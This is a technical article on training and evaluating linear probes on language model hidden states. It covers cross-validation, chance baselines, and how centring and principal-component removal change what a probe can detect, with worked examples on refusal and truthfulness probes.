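# Linear probes for two-class questions on language model hidden states: cross-validation, chance baselines and the removal of principal components

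## What a linear probe is and how one is trained and tested

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to test whether a weighted sum of those activations can pick out some property. With language models, the property is often a yes/no matter, such as whether a statement is true, whether a sentence is grammatical, or whether the model is about to decline a question. Researchers keep the model fixed while they train the probe. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced the technique in 2017, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) counts it among the most widely used tools for analysing neural representations.

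Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a vector of some thousands of numbers for each token, and revises that vector in one layer after another. The vector for one token at one layer is a hidden state, or activation. A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a weight, adds up the products, and adds an intercept b:

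score(h) = w·h + b

A positive score means "yes" and a negative score means "no". The hidden states with a score of zero form a flat boundary between the two answers. The weight vector w is perpendicular to this boundary, so researchers often call w the probe's direction.

A linear probe is deliberately simple. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) points out that it recovers only what the hidden states already encode linearly. A classifier with several layers could compute the property itself, so its success would tell us less about the model. Even so, a linear probe's score also depends on how the researcher splits the examples, what level counts as chance, and what the researcher subtracts from the hidden states first.

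### From a prompt to a score

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B, a small model with 28 layers and hidden states of 2,048 numbers. Sometimes the model declined to answer. For example, when asked which Taylor Swift album came out on April 19, 2024, it replied that there was no official announcement as of its knowledge cutoff. At other times it made up an answer, such as naming Konrad Adenauer instead of Willy Brandt as the West German chancellor of 1969–1974. The probe's task is to predict, before the model generates the first word of its reply, whether it will decline or make up an answer. Excluding correct answers left 549 examples, of which 147 were refusals and 402 were wrong answers.

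The same model labeled each reply by grading it against the known answer. A second grader with web search agreed with it on 87% of the 784 replies, so some of the probe's training labels are probably wrong.

The next step is to choose which hidden states to read. Kazei ran each prompt through the model once, without generating text, and stored the last prompt token's hidden state at 29 depths (the input to the first layer and the output of each layer). In these models a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's state can reflect the whole prompt.

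The best token position to probe depends on the question. To test whether a finished response was supported by the documents supplied with it, Rathmayr and colleagues had a separate model read the documents, the question and the response together. The last token before the response unsurprisingly scored only about 0.52, where 0.5 is chance, because the model had not yet read any of the response. The second-last token of the response scored 0.63 to 0.70, depending on the model, and the mean over all response tokens scored 0.73 to 0.80. Layers near the middle also scored 0.054 to 0.078 higher than the final layer. The mean is not always the better choice, since EleutherAI, a research group, found that mean-pooled probes did better on one collection of datasets and last-token probes did better on another.

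There is also a choice of which vector within a layer to probe. von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2024), in *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space*, list the running vector that each layer adds to, its normalised version, and the outputs of single attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens). They took the first 16 tokens of each reply and treated each token as a separate example, which increases the number of examples but not the number of independent ones.

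The result is always a table. Kazei's has 549 rows, 2,048 columns and one column of labels for each depth. The researcher fits w and b on some of the rows and uses them to score the others.

### Three ways to choose the weights

Logistic regression is the most common method. It turns the score into a probability,

p(h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

and picks the w and b that minimise

(average of ℓᵢ over the N training examples) + α‖w‖²

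where ℓᵢ is −log p(hᵢ) for a positive example and −log(1 − p(hᵢ)) for a negative one. The second term is the L2 penalty, α times the sum of the squared weights. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses exactly this objective on the last token of a sentence and tunes α on a separate development set. Many papers instead quote a number C, after scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression*, the standard software, where C is the inverse of the penalty's strength and defaults to 1.0. In the notation above, α = 1/(2CN), so that a fixed C amounts to a weaker penalty as the training set grows. Logistic regression assumes that the log-odds of the two classes change linearly with h. It makes no further assumption about how the examples of each class scatter around their mean.

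The difference-of-means probe involves no such search. Write μ₊ and μ₋ for the mean hidden states of the two classes, and Δ = μ₊ − μ₋ for the class difference. Then

w = Δ, b = −½ Δ·(μ₊ + μ₋)

The intercept places the boundary halfway between the two projected means, as in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026). This is the best linear rule if the two classes are equally common and their points form round clouds of the same size.

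Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) drops the requirement of roundness. Let Σ be the within-class covariance matrix, which records how widely examples scatter around their own class mean in each direction and how those deviations go together. LDA sets

w = Σ⁻¹Δ, b = −½ w·(μ₊ + μ₋) + log(n₊/n₋)

with n₊ and n₋ the class sizes. If both classes follow Gaussian distributions with the same Σ, this rule makes the fewest errors of any. The clouds may be long and thin, but they must have the same shape and lie the same way. With Σ proportional to the identity matrix and classes of equal size, LDA becomes the difference-of-means probe, a relation that von Rütte and colleagues also note. The same matrix gives a natural measure of how far apart the classes are, the separation

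s = √(Δᵀ Σ⁻¹ Δ)

which is the length of the class difference in units of within-class spread (the Mahalanobis distance).

A toy example shows how much the assumption can matter. Each hidden state has two numbers, which are uncorrelated within each class. The class means differ by 3 in the first number and by 1 in the second, and the within-class standard deviations are 3 and 0.5. The difference-of-means probe weights the numbers 3 to 1, which puts the mean scores of the two classes 1.11 within-class standard deviations apart. LDA weights them 1 to 12 and increases the separation to 2.24 standard deviations. Most of the usable signal is in the second number, where the class means differ by two standard deviations, compared with one in the first.

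In Kazei's data, similarly, the class difference between refusals and wrong answers at the last layer has a cosine of only 0.46 with the trained probe's direction (1 would mean the same direction). The class difference has 96% of its length in the plane of the two directions along which the hidden states vary most, and the wrong answers scatter most widely there. The trained direction has only 47% of its length in that plane and is closer to Σ⁻¹Δ. In tests by von Rütte and colleagues, logistic regression also detected concepts better than the difference of means did, though they had only 512 examples per concept.

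### More dimensions than examples

Hidden states have thousands of dimensions and labelled datasets are often smaller than that. Suppose a researcher trains on 439 of Kazei's 549 examples (four fifths of them) and replaces every label with +1 or −1 by the toss of a coin. A probe that reproduces these labels has to satisfy

w·hᵢ + b = yᵢ for every training example i

This is a system of 439 linear equations in 2,049 unknowns. It has infinitely many solutions for any set of labels as long as the vectors (hᵢ, 1) are linearly independent, which they normally are for real-valued hidden states from different prompts. The probe gets every training example right but does no better than a coin flip on new examples. Deep networks behave the same way. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) describes a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues gave random labels to the training images of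 a standard dataset. Popular networks fitted the labels almost perfectly, while the test error stayed high.

A probe can overfit even when examples outnumber dimensions. Rathmayr and colleagues had 15,090 training responses and at most 5,120 dimensions, yet their full-dimensional probe on the largest model scored 0.9995 out of 1 on the training data and 0.801 on the test data. Too few examples can also hide a signal that is there, so a low score from a small training set is poor evidence that a property is absent. In *Before the Choice* (2026), a study with 5,376 dimensions, a probe's score on a control task rose from 0.394 to 0.621 and then to 0.752 as the training set grew from about 218 examples to 421 and then to 852.

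The L2 penalty works against overfitting in two ways. First, it stops the weights from growing without limit. Without it, logistic regression on separable data has no best solution, because once w and b separate the classes, doubling them always lowers the loss. Second, it penalizes the use of low-variance directions more heavily. If the hidden states have standard deviation τ along a direction, the probe needs a weight of 1/τ for the score to change by one unit per standard deviation, which adds a penalty of α/τ². Fits to random labels tend to rely on many low-variance directions, so they incur a large penalty, but so does a fit that uses a real class difference along such a direction. If the penalty is weak enough, the probe can still fit random labels perfectly.

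The strength of the penalty can greatly change a probe's score. With C at 1.0, the default and a common setting in probing papers, the full-dimensional probes of Rathmayr and colleagues scored 0.786 to 0.851 on the test set across four models. With C tuned on the training data alone, the same hidden states gave 0.886 to 0.900. The gap can be far wider when many training labels are wrong. In *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*, Wang and Zhang (2026) corrupted 40% of the training labels for probes on image networks, and for one network tuning C raised accuracy on clean test labels from 50.2% to 85.9%. Those were ten-class probes on image features, so the size of the effect may not carry over to language models.

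### Scores and splits

Accuracy is the share of examples the probe classifies correctly. It should be compared with a baseline, because a rule that always answers "wrong" would be right on 402 of Kazei's 549 examples, or 73.2%. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy within each of the two classes, so any constant answer gets 0.5 regardless of class sizes.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. It depends only on how the examples are ranked, so it needs no threshold. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The scores quoted above from Rathmayr and colleagues are AUROCs. Under the assumptions of LDA, the best probe for classes with separation s has an AUROC of Φ(s/√2) and, if the classes are of equal size, an accuracy of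 Φ(s/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A separation of 1 gives an AUROC of 0.76 and an accuracy of 0.69, and a separation of 2 gives 0.92 and 0.84. In the toy case above, the difference-of-means probe would have an AUROC of 0.78 and the LDA probe 0.94.

Kazei's refusal probe at the last layer has an accuracy of 0.894, a balanced accuracy of 0.874 and an AUROC of 0.944. The first two figures imply that it correctly classified about 83% of the refusals and 92% of the wrong answers. A good AUROC does not guarantee a well-placed threshold. The best probe in *Grounding Probes* had a higher AUROC than a text-based detector (0.894 against 0.864) but a lower F1, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, at the default threshold.

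All of these figures are informative only when measured on examples outside the training set. scikit-learn's *Cross-validation* calls testing on the training data "a methodological mistake", and the coin-toss example shows why. The simplest remedy is to set aside one test set, but with a few hundred examples this wastes data and makes the result depend heavily on which examples are in that set. In k-fold cross-validation, the researcher divides the examples into k parts, or folds, trains on all but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats until each fold has been the test set once. The reported score is usually the mean over the folds.

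Stratified cross-validation keeps the class proportions the same in every fold. If Kazei's data were split into five folds, each would hold about 29 refusals and 80 wrong answers.

Grouped cross-validation keeps related examples in the same fold. The dataset in *Grounding Probes*, for example, has 2,514 contexts, each with responses from six text generators. The researchers first tested the probe on responses from a generator held out of training, but the prompts behind those responses were still in the training set, paired with responses from the other five generators. They therefore repeated the test with the data split by context, and the results changed little. The split has made more difference on other datasets, and a later section covers the reported errors.

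Nested cross-validation is for studies that also use the score to choose something, such as the layer or the value of C. If a researcher tries 29 layers and reports the best cross-validated accuracy, the best layer's lead is partly due to luck on those particular folds. scikit-learn's *Nested versus non-nested cross-validation* describes such a score as overly optimistic. The nested version makes the choice by running a second cross-validation inside each training portion, and uses the outer fold only for the final score. EleutherAI's procedure does the same with a single outer split. It uses 80% of the data for training, chooses among four penalty strengths with five inner folds, and then scores the probe on the test set. Many studies skip this step. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) selects the layer with the highest accuracy in its stratified five-fold test.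 Kazei likewise reports the peak over 29 depths, but warns that small margins are biased slightly upward.

These problems are forms of leakage, in which information about the test examples reaches the probe's training or the preparation of its input.

### Centring, standardising and principal components

Researchers usually preprocess hidden states before passing them to the classifier. Global centring subtracts the mean of all examples from every example. When the examples come from several tasks (datasets, topics or prompt formats), a researcher may prefer within-task centring, which subtracts from each example the mean of its own task. Standardising applies global centring and then divides each of the d numbers by its standard deviation. This affects the fit because the L2 penalty applies equally to all weights. Without standardising, a number with a large range needs only a small weight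 to change the score, so the penalty does little to limit its influence, whether or not it helps separate the classes.

Principal components (PCs) are directions that come from the data without any labels. The first is the direction along which the centred hidden states vary most, the second is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to the first, and so on. Let V be the matrix whose columns are the top k components, each of length 1, and m the mean. A researcher can then do two opposite things:

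- component truncation keeps only the top k components and replaces h with the k numbers Vᵀ(h − m);
- component removal projects those components out and keeps the rest, (h − m) − VVᵀ(h − m).

With k = 16 and 2,048 dimensions, truncation leaves 16 dimensions and removal leaves 2,032. The two are easy to confuse because papers call both PCA. When a methods section lists PCA as a step before the classifier, as Kazei and Rathmayr and colleagues do, the term means truncation, which is used to give the probe fewer ways to overfit. Removal is used to get rid of large variation unrelated to the class.

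Kazei's pipeline puts these pieces together. At each depth the procedure runs as follows:

1. Divide the examples into five stratified folds and set one aside.
2. On the other four, compute the mean and standard deviation of each of the 2,048 numbers, and standardise.
3. On the same four, find the top 16 principal components and project the examples onto them.
4. Fit a logistic regression with C = 1.0 to the 16 resulting numbers.
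5. Apply the stored means, standard deviations, components and weights to the fold left out, and record the accuracy.
6. Repeat for the other four folds and average.

Steps 2 to 4 use only the training folds, so the preparation leaks no information from the test fold. The projection reduces the number of parameters to fit from 2,049 to 17, which gives about 26 training examples per parameter instead of about 0.2. The choice of 16 dimensions does not seem to be critical, since Kazei tried values from 4 to 64 and the best accuracy for each property stayed within a band of 5 percentage points. For refusals against wrong answers, the probe was most accurate at the last depth, where it reached 0.894. A classifier that used only the words of the question reached 0.820, which is arguably a fairer baseline than the 0.732 of a constant guess.

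For all its stages, this pipeline is still one weighted sum of the raw hidden state. Let D be the diagonal matrix of the standard deviations, and let u and c be the weights and intercept of the logistic regression. The 16 numbers are z = VᵀD⁻¹(h − m), and so

u·z + c = (D⁻¹Vu)·h + [c − (D⁻¹Vu)·m]

The vector D⁻¹Vu has 2,048 entries and acts directly on h; the bracketed term is a constant. Rathmayr and colleagues derive the same result for their probe, which uses 512 components. Scoring a new example takes one dot product. Truncation affects only training, where it restricts the weight vector to combinations of the top k components. If the researcher keeps all the components, this restriction disappears, and PCA, as Wang and Zhang write, "would merely reparameterize a linear probe". Component removal also reduces to a single weight vector, restricted to the directions that truncation would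 discard.

### Readable and used

A successful probe shows that a property can be read out of the hidden states, but not that the model uses it. The information may be left over from earlier processing, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* observes, and not used in any later computation.

Several experiments have found that a probe can read information from hidden states that has no matching effect on the model's output. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer recovered the correct answer with an accuracy of 0.739 on trials where the model had answered wrongly. A low probe score also does not prove that hidden states are irrelevant to the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, the hidden states at the objects' positions influenced the answer, although a probe could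 barely read the count from them. In the final layer, a probe could easily read the count from the states at those positions, but they no longer influenced the answer.

To show that a model uses the information a probe finds, a researcher has to change the hidden state and see whether the output changes. Kazei added the refusal direction to the hidden states of 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly. When the added vector was slightly shorter than the hidden state itself, 97% of the replies opened with a typical refusal phrase, but only 30% were actual refusals. A second probe separated correct answers from the rest with an accuracy of 0.824 (a constant guess gets 0.700), but its direction had no comparable effect. Moving the hidden states either way along it changed a few answers at about the same rate, mostly on the same few borderline questions. A probe's accuracy also does not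 predict how strongly its direction will affect the output. Kazei refitted the refusal probe on hidden states taken just before the model's final normalisation step. The new probe classified almost equally well (88.9% against 89.4%), but its direction turned only 41% of first words into refusal openers, compared with 92% for the original direction.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, split the direction of a probe for true and false statements on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into features. They did this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They then deleted features from the hidden states and measured how many of the model's answers flipped. Deleting features that weighed heavily in the probe and to which the model's answer was also sensitive flipped between 13% and 27% of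 the answers, depending on how many features were deleted. Deleting features that only weighed heavily in the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random features flipped 1%. The model's answer was sensitive to only about one in eight of the probe's top features.

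## What the algebra says about subtracting means and removing components

A few lines of algebra are enough to work out what centring and component removal do to a probe. For the worked numbers, we assume that both classes follow Gaussian distributions with the same within-class covariance Σ, and that the researcher has enough examples to know all means and covariances exactly. We consider sampling noise later, in the cases where it matters.

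### The best score a linear probe can reach

Under these assumptions, the scores that a weight vector w produces have the same variance in both classes, wᵀΣw, and their class means differ by w·Δ. Draw one positive and one negative example at random. The gap between their scores has mean w·Δ and variance 2wᵀΣw, and the AUROC is the probability that this gap is above zero:

AUROC(w) = Φ( w·Δ / √(2 wᵀΣw) )

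By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, (w·Δ)² is at most (wᵀΣw)(ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ), and the two sides are equal when w is proportional to Σ⁻¹Δ, the direction that LDA uses. The second bracket is s², the squared separation. This gives the formula quoted earlier for the best linear probe:

AUROC = Φ(s/√2)

In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail*, Hai and Li (2026) prove this for probes that detect demographic attributes and add that no classifier of any kind can do better on such data. On synthetic data with known separations, their formulas matched the measured AUROC to within 0.006–0.013.

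The curve is very flat at the top, with an AUROC of 0.998 at a separation of 4 and 1.000 at a separation of 8, so s is hard to estimate from a near-perfect score. Hai and Li estimated separations of about 8 to 40 for sentences with explicit demographic markers, all in this flat region. However, removing components can have opposite effects at separations of 4 and 8.

### Global centring

Let m be the mean of all examples. A probe on the centred hidden states computes

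w·(h − m) + b = w·h + (b − w·m)

which is a probe on the raw hidden states with the same weights and a different intercept. The reverse also holds, so the two sets of possible probes are identical. If the training procedure leaves the intercept free and penalises only the weights, as the logistic regression objective given earlier does, both fits end up with the same weights and the same scores. The difference-of-means probe and LDA do not change either, because m cancels out of both Δ and Σ. If global centring seems to improve such a probe, the likely explanation is that something else changed as well, or that the optimiser had not converged on the raw data.

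This only works if the training and test examples have the same m subtracted. If a researcher instead subtracts the test set's own mean from the test examples, every test score shifts by the same amount. This doesn't affect the ranking or the AUROC, but it can move examples across the threshold and change the accuracy.

Global centring matters for a probe without an intercept, because its boundary has to pass through the origin. If a hidden state were a single number, with positives near 11 and negatives near 9, every score would have the same sign and no weight could separate the classes. After subtracting 10, any positive weight separates them. With thousands of dimensions, the missing intercept usually matters less, because a direction in which all examples have nearly the same value can act as one.

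A penalised intercept causes a milder version of the same problem. The scikit-learn documentation page *sklearn.linear_model.LogisticRegression* describes an implementation, built on LIBLINEAR, that treats the intercept as the weight of an extra constant feature and penalises it like any other weight. A probe on uncentred data may need a large intercept, so the penalty can worsen the fit. Centring the data would avoid this.

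Cosine similarity also depends on the origin. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98. Subtracting their mean, (10, 0), changes the cosine to −1. The same two hidden states can therefore look almost identical or exactly opposed, depending on whether the researcher centred them first.

The third change is to principal components computed without centring, for instance by applying a singular value decomposition directly to the raw hidden states. *An eigenanalysis of data centering in machine learning* (Honeine, 2014) shows that the matrix behind uncentred PCA is the covariance matrix plus mmᵀ, where m is the mean. If the mean is long compared with the spread of the data, the first uncentred component points almost along the mean. For two uncorrelated variables with variances 1 and 9 and a mean of (10, 0), the uncentred second moments are 101 and 9, so the first uncentred component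 lies along the first axis, whereas the first ordinary component lies along the second. A paper could describe removing either component as "we removed the top component". If the classes differ along the first axis, removing the uncentred component deletes the class difference, while removing the ordinary one leaves it intact.

### Within-task centring

Consider a single task in which a share p of the examples is positive. Its mean is pμ₊ + (1−p)μ₋, and subtracting it moves the class means to

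- (1−p)Δ for the positives;
- −pΔ for the negatives.

Subtracting each task's mean from its hidden states leaves the distance between the two class means, Δ, unchanged. For a probe trained and tested within one task, this is the same as global centring and is harmless. It can harm a probe trained on several tasks pooled together if their proportions of positives differ, because the new origin then falls at a different point between the class means in each task. The mean of the positives ends up 0.1Δ from the origin in a task with 90% positives, but 0.9Δ from it in a task with 10% positives.

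Suppose that the class difference Δ is the same in every task, that task t has a share pₜ of positives, and that the overall share is p̄. Averaging over all positives and all negatives gives

pooled class difference after centring = Δ × [average of pₜ(1−pₜ)] / [p̄(1−p̄)]

where larger tasks count for more in the average. The fraction is 1 if every task has the same share of positives. Otherwise it is smaller, and it keeps falling as the shares move apart.

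When all the positives come from one task and all the negatives from another, subtracting each task's mean completely removes the difference between the class means, Δ, whatever its length. The fraction of positives, p, is 1 in the first task and 0 in the second, so the positive mean moves to (1−1)Δ = 0 and the negative mean to −0Δ = 0.

In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues derive the smallest change to a set of vectors that erases the class difference. If the label of every example is known, this change subtracts each example's class mean and adds back the overall mean. When every task contains a single class, within-task centring is the same operation up to a constant shift, so it erases the signal the probe was meant to find.

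Leaving the data uncentred does not fix this design. The raw difference between the two groups is Δ plus the difference between the two tasks' offsets (the shifts that topic, format or length give to every example of a task). No calculation on these examples alone can separate the two terms.

Suppose two tasks are the same size, but one has 90% positives and the other has 10%. There is no task offset, Δ has length 2, and the within-class standard deviation is 1 in every direction. Before centring, positives scatter around +1 and negatives around −1 along the class axis, so a threshold at 0 classifies Φ(1), or 84%, of the examples correctly in both tasks.

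Within-task centring moves the four groups as follows:

| Task | Positives, before | Positives, after | Negatives, before | Negatives, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% positive | +1 | +0.2 | −1 | −1.8 |
| 10% positive | +1 | +1.8 | −1 | −0.2 |

Nine tenths of all positives are now at +0.2, and nine tenths of all negatives are at −0.2. With the common threshold at 0, the share of positives that the probe gets right is

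0.9 × Φ(0.2) + 0.1 × Φ(1.8) = 0.62

and by symmetry the share for negatives is the same. Accuracy has fallen from 84% to 62%, and the pooled AUROC from 0.92 to 0.67. The pooled class difference has shrunk to 0.09/0.25 = 0.36 of its former length.

The AUROC within each task is still 0.92. Separate thresholds, at −0.8 for the mostly positive task and +0.8 for the mostly negative one, would bring the accuracy back to 84%. In general, the midpoint between the class means after centring is (½−p)Δ, where p is the share of positives in the task, so setting the threshold requires knowing p and therefore having labels for that task.

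Within-task centring is still worth considering because real tasks have offsets. Suppose two tasks each have 50% positives and the same class difference of 2, but every example in one task is shifted by 10 along the class axis. A probe that uses only this axis has a pooled AUROC of 0.71, because most comparisons between examples from different tasks depend on the task rather than the class. Within-task centring raises it to 0.92. Offsets can also inflate a score. If one task has 90% positives and the other 10%, a probe that only detects the task is 90% accurate.

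Accuracy may therefore fall after within-task centring because centring removes an offset that lets the probe tell tasks apart, or because it shrinks a real class difference. The worked case had no such offset, so the shrinking caused the whole drop of 22 percentage points.

Gene expression researchers have met the same problem, with laboratory batches in place of tasks. *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences* (Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig, 2015) gives the algebra for subtracting batch means. The subtraction removes unwanted variation and makes group differences easier to detect if the study groups are equally represented in all batches. Otherwise, it reduces the group differences, and with three or more groups it can also create differences between groups that are the same.

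An alternative is to estimate the class difference from comparisons inside each batch and then subtract only the batch offsets. This keeps Δ at its full length on average, but errors in the estimated offsets remain in the data, and ignoring them makes the results look more certain than they are. Nygaard and colleagues compare the effective sample size with the nominal one. For two classes, the ratio of effective to nominal size equals the factor by which centring shrinks Δ. With the 90% and 10% tasks it is 0.36, so 1,000 examples carry as much information about the class difference as 360 examples from balanced tasks. Collecting more examples in the same proportions does not improve the ratio.

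### Where the class difference falls among the principal components

Principal components come from the total covariance matrix, and a class difference adds to it. After global centring, the share p of positives has its mean at (1−p)Δ and the share 1−p of negatives has its mean at −pΔ, so the class means contribute

p(1−p)²ΔΔᵀ + (1−p)p²ΔΔᵀ = p(1−p)ΔΔᵀ

and the total covariance is

total covariance = Σ + p(1−p)ΔΔᵀ

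A longer class difference therefore produces more variance along its own direction, and PCA ranks that direction higher.

In an example with three uncorrelated axes and two equally common classes (p = ½), the classes differ only along the first axis, where the within-class variance is 1. The second axis carries nuisance variation with variance 9, and the third has variance 1. The total variance along the first axis is 1 + d²/4, where d is the distance between the class means.

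| Length of Δ | Total variance on the class axis | Rank of the class axis | AUROC, nothing removed | AUROC, one component removed | AUROC, two removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 2nd | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 17 | 1st | 1.000 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the class difference is 4, removing one component deletes the nuisance axis and the best probe performs exactly as well as before. Removing a second component deletes the class axis. If the class difference is 8, the class axis is already the first component, so the stronger signal is lost first and removing one component leaves the best probe at chance. The AUROC before removal can't be used to predict this, because the values for the two cases, 0.998 and 1.000, would be hard to tell apart in a real experiment.

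In this setting the class axis becomes the first component once d exceeds √32, or about 5.7. This threshold depends on how common the positives are in the dataset. The class axis comes first when 1 + p(1−p)d² is greater than 9, that is, when

d > √( 8 / (p(1−p)) )

The threshold rises to 9.4 with 10% positives and to 28.4 with 1%. In both cases, a class difference of 8 adds less variance than the nuisance axis, so it survives the removal of one component. For d = 8, this holds whenever positives make up less than about 15% of the data. If two researchers probed the same model for the same property and each removed one component, a difference in class balance alone could make one lose the entire signal and the other none of it.

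Rescaling the variables can also change how PCA ranks the components. *On Using Principal Components before Separating a Mixture* (Chang, 1983) examined how rescaling moves information about the classes from one component to another. In the three-axis example, standardising would give every axis a total variance of 1, so PCA would have no basis for ranking them.

Combining within-task centring with component removal can be worse than using either one alone. Suppose that 8 of the 9 units of variance on the nuisance axis come from two balanced tasks of equal size, with offsets of +2.83 and −2.83, and that the class difference is 4. Removing one component takes out the task offset and leaves the class difference intact. Centring does the same, because both tasks are balanced. If the researcher centres first and then removes a component, centring reduces the nuisance variance from 9 to 1. The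 class axis, with a variance of 5, is then the first component, so the removal step deletes it.

Real class differences seldom lie along a single component. To handle the general case, let vₖ be the k-th principal component and λₖ the total variance along it, and define

θₖ = (vₖ·Δ)² / λₖ

Let q be the sum of θₖ over the components that the researcher keeps. The squared separation that remains is

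s² (kept) = q / (1 − p(1−p)q)

PCA ranks components by λₖ, but a component contributes to the separation through θₖ, so ranking components by their contribution can give a very different order. Chang derived a relation between the separation and any subset of components, and used it to show that the components with the most variance do not necessarily carry the most information about the classes.

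Chang warned about component truncation. In one of his examples, which has 15 dimensions, the information is in the first and last components. *Dimension reduction for model-based clustering* (2015) simulated 300 points from this example and found that a plot of the first two components did not reveal the two classes. Truncating to two components would lose part of the signal here, but so would removing the first. In the three-axis example with d = 4, truncating to one component keeps only nuisance variation and leaves the probe at chance, while removing one component loses no signal. With d = 8 the results are reversed.

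### Why removal helps some probes

Removal can raise a probe's score even when it deletes part of the class difference. Take two dimensions with equally common classes and

Σ = [[10, 9], [9, 10]], Δ = (2, 0)

The two numbers are strongly correlated within each class, and only the first differs between the classes. The best linear probe has weights proportional to (10, −9). The negative weight on the second number cancels most of the variation that the two numbers share. For this probe, s² = 4 × 10/19 = 2.11, so s = 1.45 and the AUROC is Φ(1.45/√2) = 0.85.

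The difference-of-means probe has weights (2, 0), so it ignores the second number and leaves all the shared variation in the score. The class means are therefore only 2/√10 = 0.63 standard deviations apart, and the AUROC is 0.67.

Now remove the first principal component. The total covariance is [[11, 9], [9, 10]], with variances of 19.5 and 1.49 along its components. The first component points along (0.73, 0.69), which is roughly the direction of the shared variation. Removing it leaves only the direction (0.69, −0.73). Along this direction the class difference is 1.37 and the within-class standard deviation is 1.01, giving a separation of 1.36 and an AUROC of 0.83. Since only one direction is left, every sensible probe now has the same weights up to scale:

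| Probe | AUROC before removal | AUROC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Best linear probe (LDA) | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Difference of means | 0.67 | 0.83 |

A study that used only the difference of means would report a large gain from the removal, and one that used LDA would report a small loss. In both cases, the removal deletes more than half of the squared length of Δ, but the deleted part is nearly useless because the within-class standard deviation in that direction is 4.4.

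Kazei's data on refusals have some of the same geometry. The class difference Δ lies almost entirely in the plane of the two directions of greatest variation, but the trained probe's direction lies much less in that plane. Projecting out the plane would leave 28% of the length of Δ and 88% of the length of the trained direction. The remaining length of Δ is therefore a poor guide to how much a well-trained probe would lose.

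Removing components cannot raise the best score possible with unlimited data. A probe trained after removal is still a weighted sum of the raw hidden state, so it was already available before removal. Any improvement must come from how the researcher chooses the weights.

The difference of means benefits because it does not account for Σ. Logistic regression with a very strong penalty has a similar weakness. The penalty keeps its weights close to zero, where the loss falls fastest in the direction of Δ, so the fitted direction is close to the difference of means.

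Removing components can also help the difference of means by reducing the effect of sampling noise. With n₊ positives and n₋ negatives, the estimated class difference has an error variance of λ(1/n₊ + 1/n₋) along a direction where the within-class variance is λ. Suppose the classes differ by 4 along an axis with a within-class variance of 1, and a nuisance axis has a variance of 100 and no class difference. With unlimited data, the probe would give the nuisance axis no weight and have an AUROC of 0.998. With 50 examples per class, the error variance along that axis is 100 × (1/50 + 1/50) = 4, so the estimated difference is typically off by about 2. An error of 2 adds 2² × 100 = 400 to the variance of the score, compared with 16 from the class axis, and lowers the AUROC to about 0.71. Removing the first component, which is the nuisance axis, restores the AUROC to nearly 0.998.

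The limit on what removal can achieve does not apply to within-task centring. Removal applies the same fixed calculation to every hidden state, whereas within-task centring also uses the task label, which a single hidden state may not reveal. This extra information raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.92 for the two shifted tasks.

### Equal class means as a test for deletion

Belrose and colleagues prove that preprocessing has deleted everything a linear probe could learn exactly when the two class means are equal. No linear probe can then achieve a lower expected loss than a constant answer, for any loss that is convex in the probe's score, such as the logistic loss or the squared error. Their method, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), builds on this theorem.

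If the class means are equal, no linear probe can achieve a lower average convex loss than a constant score. Any linear probe then has the same average score in both classes. By Jensen's inequality, the average loss over each class is at least the loss at that average score, so giving every example that score would do at least as well.

For the other direction, start a logistic regression at the best constant answer, with w = 0 and the intercept set to match the share p of positives. The gradient of the expected loss with respect to w at that point is

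−p(1−p)Δ

If the difference between the class means, Δ, is not zero, a small step from w = 0 in the direction of Δ lowers the loss, so the constant answer is not optimal. The gradient of the loss at w = 0, with its sign reversed, is the covariance between the hidden state and a label coded as 0 or 1. The class means are therefore equal exactly when the label has zero covariance with every coordinate of the hidden state.

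The theorem gives a simple test of whether preprocessing has removed the linear signal. If the preprocessing multiplies each hidden state by a matrix P and adds a constant, the difference between the class means, Δ, becomes PΔ, and the linear signal is gone exactly when PΔ = 0. For component removal, P = I − VVᵀ, so the signal is gone when Δ lies in the span of the removed components. For truncation, P = Vᵀ, so the signal is gone when Δ is orthogonal to all the kept components. Within-task centring is not a fixed matrix, but the researcher can compute the pooled class means afterwards and compare them.

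If the test shows equal means, a chance-level score after preprocessing is not evidence that the model lacks the property. A non-zero difference is less informative because the test detects only complete deletion. For the 90% and 10% tasks, the pooled difference is still 0.36Δ, although accuracy has dropped to 62%. Measuring partial damage requires comparing the separation s before and after preprocessing.

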